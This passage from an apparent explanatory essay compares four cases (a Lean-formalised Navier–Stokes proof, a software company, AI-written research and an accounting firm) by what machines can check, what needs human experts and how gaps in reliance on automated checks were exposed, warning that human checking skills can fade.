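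The case is good evidence that a whole firm can miss such a loss, and it gives a believable account of how. It is weaker evidence of what caused the loss. The researchers reconstructed events afterwards and had no test of the accountants' skills from before they relied on the software. Some employees may never have learned the rules, which would be a failure of training rather than deskilling. People also struggle to remember accurately how much attention they paid to something they didn't think was a problem.

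### Who could check, and what exposed the gap

The cases differ in how much a machine can check and in who found the problem.

| Case | What a machine can check | What needs an expert | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Every step of the Lean version | Whether the Lean version matches the problem and the paper | Outside researchers compared the code with the paper |
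| Software company | Whether the code runs and passes its tests | Whether it has faults that the tests miss | University researchers analysed the review records |
| AI-written research | Whether the experiments give the same numbers again | Whether the numbers support the conclusion | People who had studied the same question graded it |
| Accounting firm | Whether the totals add up | Whether the figures follow the accounting rules | The firm dropped the software and a client found errors |

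Mathematics is in by far the best position. Even if the Lean code and the paper differ, the kernel's check of the code still holds, and anyone with suitable training can compare the two at any time. In the other cases, no machine can make the central judgement, so the check is only as good as the people doing it. The accounting firm was in the worst position because the people it would have asked to do the check were the ones whose skill had faded.

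In each case, the people who found the problem had information that the usual measures of success left out, such as the text of the paper or months of their own work on the question. Those measures had shown no problem, since the proof had passed its check, the software company was meeting its target, the agents' experiments ran and the accountants' reports had been correct. Only the accounting firm had to lose its software before it found the problem. It could have discovered this much more easily by having someone prepare one client's report by hand each year and comparing it with the software's version.

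Mathematicians could lose this advantage, because reading a formal statement and its definitions is a skill that needs practice. OpenAI's model already writes papers that come with Lean translations, and mathematicians with hundreds of them to read will be tempted to have another model check that each paper matches its translation. If they did, the kernel would still reliably reject faulty steps, but fewer people would practise reading the statements, and a mismatch like the one Hansen's team found could go unnoticed for much longer.
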